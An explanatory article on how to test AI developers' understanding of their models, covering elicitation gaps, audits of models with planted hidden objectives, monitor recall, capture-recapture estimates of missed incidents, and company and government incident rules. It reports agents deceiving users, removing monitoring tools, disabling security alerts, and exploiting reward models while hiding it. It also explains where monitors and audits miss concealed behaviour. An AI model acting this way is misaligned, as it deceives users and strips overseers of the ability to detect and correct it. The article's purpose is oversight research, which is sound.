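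Staff can only record predictions about questions that somebody has thought of, which is a serious limitation. A developer could partly address this by also predicting how often it will be surprised, for example how many serious abilities that its own tests missed will appear in users' reports in the first month.

### What outsiders can get from the same model

The elicitation gap is normally unknown, because nobody knows what a model can do at its best. But an outside team can show that the gap is at least a certain size:

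minimum gap = outsiders' best score − developer's best score

If outsiders regularly get much more out of a developer's models than the developer does, its safety cases fail where they claim that its tests bring out hidden abilities. In one such comparison, METR scored 0.51 on a set of research tasks, while Anthropic scored 0.21 with the same model. The same kind of comparison can reveal dispositions that a developer missed. For example, AISI's exercise brought out attacks by Astra that OpenAI's own test had not.

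A gap of zero is much less informative, because the outsiders may have used the same methods as the developer, or had only a few days, as Apollo did with Astra. Too few people can do this work, also. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation was struggling to hire researchers, although it had raised plenty of money.

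Luck can exaggerate the gap too. Suppose a model averages 50 per cent on a test with either team's set-up, and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points. Outsiders who run the test ten times and report their best result can expect to beat the average by nearly 8 points without discovering anything. They can avoid this by running their best set-up again and reporting only the new result.

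### Models with planted faults

A developer can find out how often its auditors would miss a dangerous model by giving them one. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, described such an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They worked with a model that had a secret aim, to please the reward models used in training. A reward model is a program that scores another model's answers, and it can have odd preferences that a clever model could exploit. The researchers planted the aim as follows:

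1. They trained the model on invented documents, which described dozens of supposed quirks of reward models, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate.
2. They trained it to exploit many of these quirks.
3. They trained it not to admit what it was doing.

The model also exploited quirks that it had read about but never practised, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim and not just a set of habits.

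Four teams who did not know about the aim then investigated the model. Three had the model's weights and training data, and they found the aim by searching the data, questioning the model in unusual ways and examining its internal activity. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read the answers, which is all that most outsiders can do with a commercial model.

On these figures, a dangerous model would pass the audit 25 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent of models are dangerous and 95 per cent of safe ones pass, a clean audit would lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 to 2.8 per cent. But four teams are too few for a reliable rate, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of teams that would succeed runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. All four teams also investigated the same fault.

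Later experiments replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can investigate many more models. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave an agent the same model. It found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of its attempts, and in 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. With a 42 per cent detection rate, an audit that found nothing would lower the chance of danger only from 10 per cent to 6.4 per cent.

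*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, including flattery and secret political loyalties. An auditing agent's success in finding these behaviours depended greatly on how the researchers had planted them. Models trained on invented documents were easier to catch than models trained on examples of the behaviour. Some tools produced useful evidence by themselves but did not help the agent reach the right conclusion.

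Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so tests that use planted faults may overstate how well auditors would do in practice. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, anyone who searched the training data could find documents that described the fault. Auditors of OpenAI's research model would have had no such documents showing that it had learned to look for forbidden routes. Auditors in an experiment also suspect that there is a fault to find. A fair test would include models with no planted fault, so that auditors who always report one would sometimes be wrong.

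Developers can also plant faults in their logs. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends live monitoring with high recall, which means catching a large share of all misbehaviour. Recall can't be calculated from the alarms alone, because they don't show how much the monitor missed. If staff add 50 realistic fake incidents to a month's records and the monitor catches 40 of them, its recall is about 80 per cent. If it also caught 12 real incidents, there were probably about 15 in total. That total will be too low if the real incidents were better hidden than the fake ones.

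### Incident records

Evidence from real incidents avoids the doubt about whether a test was realistic. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have actually observed AI systems do (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). A useful record should include at least four times for each incident: when the first trace appeared, when somebody noticed it, when somebody able to stop the incident understood it, and when the incident stopped. It should also include whether the developer or an outsider found the incident.

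It is easy to blame the wrong stage for a delay without knowing when an incident happened, when the developer noticed it and when the developer disclosed it. The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police on 18 July became public on 9 October, 83 days later. It went undetected for the first 72 of those days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. Anthropic then made it public within 11 days, so most of the delay came before the company noticed. OpenAI told Australia about the intrusion into the country's Medicare statistics portal 84 days after it happened. The company had learned of the intrusion in August, so 10 to 40 days of that delay came after it knew.

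By contrast, OpenAI noticed the incident of 20 September quickly but was slow to stop it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that the company's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it 3 minutes later. But the automatic kill switch failed, and the training run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI took 18 minutes to notice this incident, whereas in the summer it took 54 days after staff had first seen the agents' behaviour. This is good evidence that its monitoring has improved, but it is only one case.

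Detection times in such a record tend to look better than they are, because the record leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet. Suppose that ten incidents happen on the first day of a month. The developer finds five after one day, three after 60 days and the other two never. At the end of the month, its average detection time is one day. By the end of the third month, it is 23 days. The average rose because the early figure left out the slow cases, not because monitoring became worse. A developer should therefore search old logs again regularly and update the figures for past months, as Anthropic did in effect when it reviewed its 141,000 test runs.

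Incident counts depend on what people include. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents at several companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Mitiga co-founder estimates that four developers disclosed roughly 30 between July and October and that the real number is over 80. Tom's Hardware cites a report by Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, many of them failed attempts. A company that records every failed attempt will look worse than one that records only successes, even if its models behave better.

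Agents can also interfere with the evidence. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* covers new government advice on this, and a later article from the same publication describes the two OpenAI agents that weakened monitoring during ordinary coding work. One, running on Astra, removed a monitoring tool from a user's code and told the user it had not. The other, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, turned off automatic security alerts because of an earlier instruction not to send Slack messages to an OpenAI team. OpenAI recommends keeping records of agents' activity in storage where nobody can change them. The Mitiga co-founder suggests relying on logs from the systems an agent connects to, because the agent does not write them.

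### Estimating the incidents that nobody found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and checking how many in a second catch are marked. Since the early 1990s, software engineers have used the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults their reviewers have missed. A developer could use this method on its logs.

Suppose that two teams search the same month of logs without seeing each other's results. One finds 24 incidents and the other finds 20, and 12 of these are the same. The second team therefore found 12 of the first team's 24, or half. If it finds about half of everything, its own 20 incidents are half of the total, which must be about 40:

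estimated total = 24 × 20 / 12 = 40

Together the teams found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different incidents, so about 8 remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and the total could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to about 48.

The method assumes that the second team is as likely to find an incident that the first team found as one that it missed. When the teams work in similar ways, this is false, and the estimate is too low:

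| Incidents found by both teams | Different incidents found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (the teams use the same monitoring tool) | 26 | 27 | 1 |
| 12 (the teams work independently) | 32 | 40 | 8 |
| 4 (each team looks for different things) | 40 | 120 | 80 |

In the top row, the teams have found fewer incidents than in the other rows, but the formula estimates that they missed almost none. In the bottom row, the formula errs in the opposite direction. If one team looks mainly for hacking and the other mainly for lying, they will find few of the same incidents, and the formula will greatly overestimate how many they missed.

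Capture-recapture is good at revealing careless searches but poor at revealing successful concealment, because incidents that neither team could find do not affect the estimate. If agents had erased every trace of another 20 incidents, the teams would still report 24 and 20 incidents, with 12 in common, and the formula would still give 40 when the true total was 60.

The developer's team and an outside team can also make similar mistakes if both use the same AI model to read the logs. Hjalmar Wijk of METR called the AI analysis of the Hugging Face records "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. If the model accepts an agent's excuses, both teams would overlook the same incidents and then estimate that few were missing. At least one team should use a different company's model, and people should read a random sample of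 the logs themselves.

The outsiders' estimate is also weaker if the developer withholds some incidents for commercial or security reasons, because it then covers only the rest. The developer can reduce this problem by stating how many incidents it withheld and of what kind.

### What developers have promised

OpenAI has gone furthest in promising safety cases for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. By 18 November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced them.

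OpenAI's training safety guidelines require someone outside the training team to write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the team must answer it, according to the financial journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run stops automatically. After a serious incident, OpenAI is to study what in the training caused the behaviour and publish what it learns.

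The dissenting report resembles the risk case that Clymer and colleagues recommend, except that an employee writes it. The veto would have been useful on 27 June only if the warning had reached somebody with veto power. The main evidence these guidelines would produce to test OpenAI's understanding is incident records. They also call for thresholds on how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and for constant attacks on the company's own sandboxes, which measure how well it contains its models. They do not require staff to predict test results. The Indian Express adds that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment.

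Anthropic's Risk Reports, published under its Responsible Scaling Policy, describe the dangers of its models and how it deals with them. Anthropic writes these reports itself, so they do not by themselves test its judgement. If a report gave the probability that a model would, for instance, break into an outside system in the next six months, a later report could score that prediction against what happened.

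Both companies have also agreed to let outside experts work inside them. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic wants these embedded evaluators to have about the same access as employees, which would let them watch training and question staff. They could compare the best results they get from a model with the company's own, or run audits with planted faults. The experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that this access matters a great deal.

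Whether embedded evaluators will use it depends partly on their ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, a consultancy that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will also pay Accenture for the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not do other significant business with the companies they assess. Non-profits have a milder version of the same problem. METR and Redwood acknowledged in a footnote to their report on the Hugging Face attack that their work depends on strong working relationships with companies.

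METR has called for independent researchers to lead, or at least closely review, investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants them to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned repair would address the cause. They would need to interview staff, read complete records, run the models and search the training data. They might also retrain the model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Such an inquiry would add the cause to the incident record and test whether the developer had understood it. It could take months, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

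### What governments ask for

On 16 October 2026 three American agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of advanced AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. Shared definitions would let outsiders compare companies, and near-misses are valuable because there are more of them to learn from.

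Under the practices, developers should report both kinds of event to the government and tell the public as early as feasible. The suggested measures also include planting canaries (decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches somewhere it should not be) and attacking the monitors to see what they miss. If companies followed the practices, they would produce incident records and some evidence from planted faults, but the practices are voluntary. The definition also leaves out cases in which an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, so the counts would not cover all the harm that agents do.

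Even willing companies will find it difficult to keep good records. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a government workshop pointed out that an AI system may act differently under the same conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. This makes the original records more important. The practices include having operators preserve the model and its environment for investigators. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the government plans further guidance on logging and sharing evidence.

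New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. A bill in the US Senate would set the same time limit for the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. Such a limit speeds up reporting but does not shorten the delay in recognising an incident, because the 72 hours start only when the company has understood what happened. Legislators could also require developers to report the date of the first trace of the incident, which would reveal that delay even if the law set no limit on it.

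European law offers the best prospect of independent elicitation by a government. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. Those experts could get a better result from the model than its developer did, or audit it alongside models with planted faults. What they learn will depend on whether the Commission can recruit people with the necessary skills, who are already scarce. Illinois relies on audits. An auditor allowed to run the model could do much more than one who only checks that the developer followed its own procedures. That narrower check would produce none of the four kinds of evidence, because a company can follow its procedures and still misjudge its model.

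| Promise or rule | Evidence about the developer's understanding |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Incident records, with causes |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Scored predictions, if the reports state probabilities and check them later |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent elicitation and planted-fault audits, if the company allows them |
| METR's proposed inquiries | Incident records, with causes |
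| The US agencies' practices | Incident records and some planted faults |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident records |
| The European Commission's powers | Independent elicitation, and possibly planted-fault audits |
| Illinois's audits | Independent elicitation, if auditors may test the models |

Rules also have limits. David Robinson, the lead writer of the Astra system card, resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes his argument that the problem lies deeper than specific rules or new laws, in the companies' culture. Mowshowitz agrees that people determined to get round a rule will manage it. A training team could write its dissenting reports as a formality, much as the Nimrod's safety case was written in the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway.

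Scored predictions are harder to treat as a formality, because each one eventually proves right or wrong. They also take the fewest resources of the four methods, and they reveal no trade secrets if an outsider holds the list and publishes only the score. But none of these promises or rules requires them. Developers who believe they understand their models better than anyone else could start with the next launch by recording what they expect the model to do in its first month of use.
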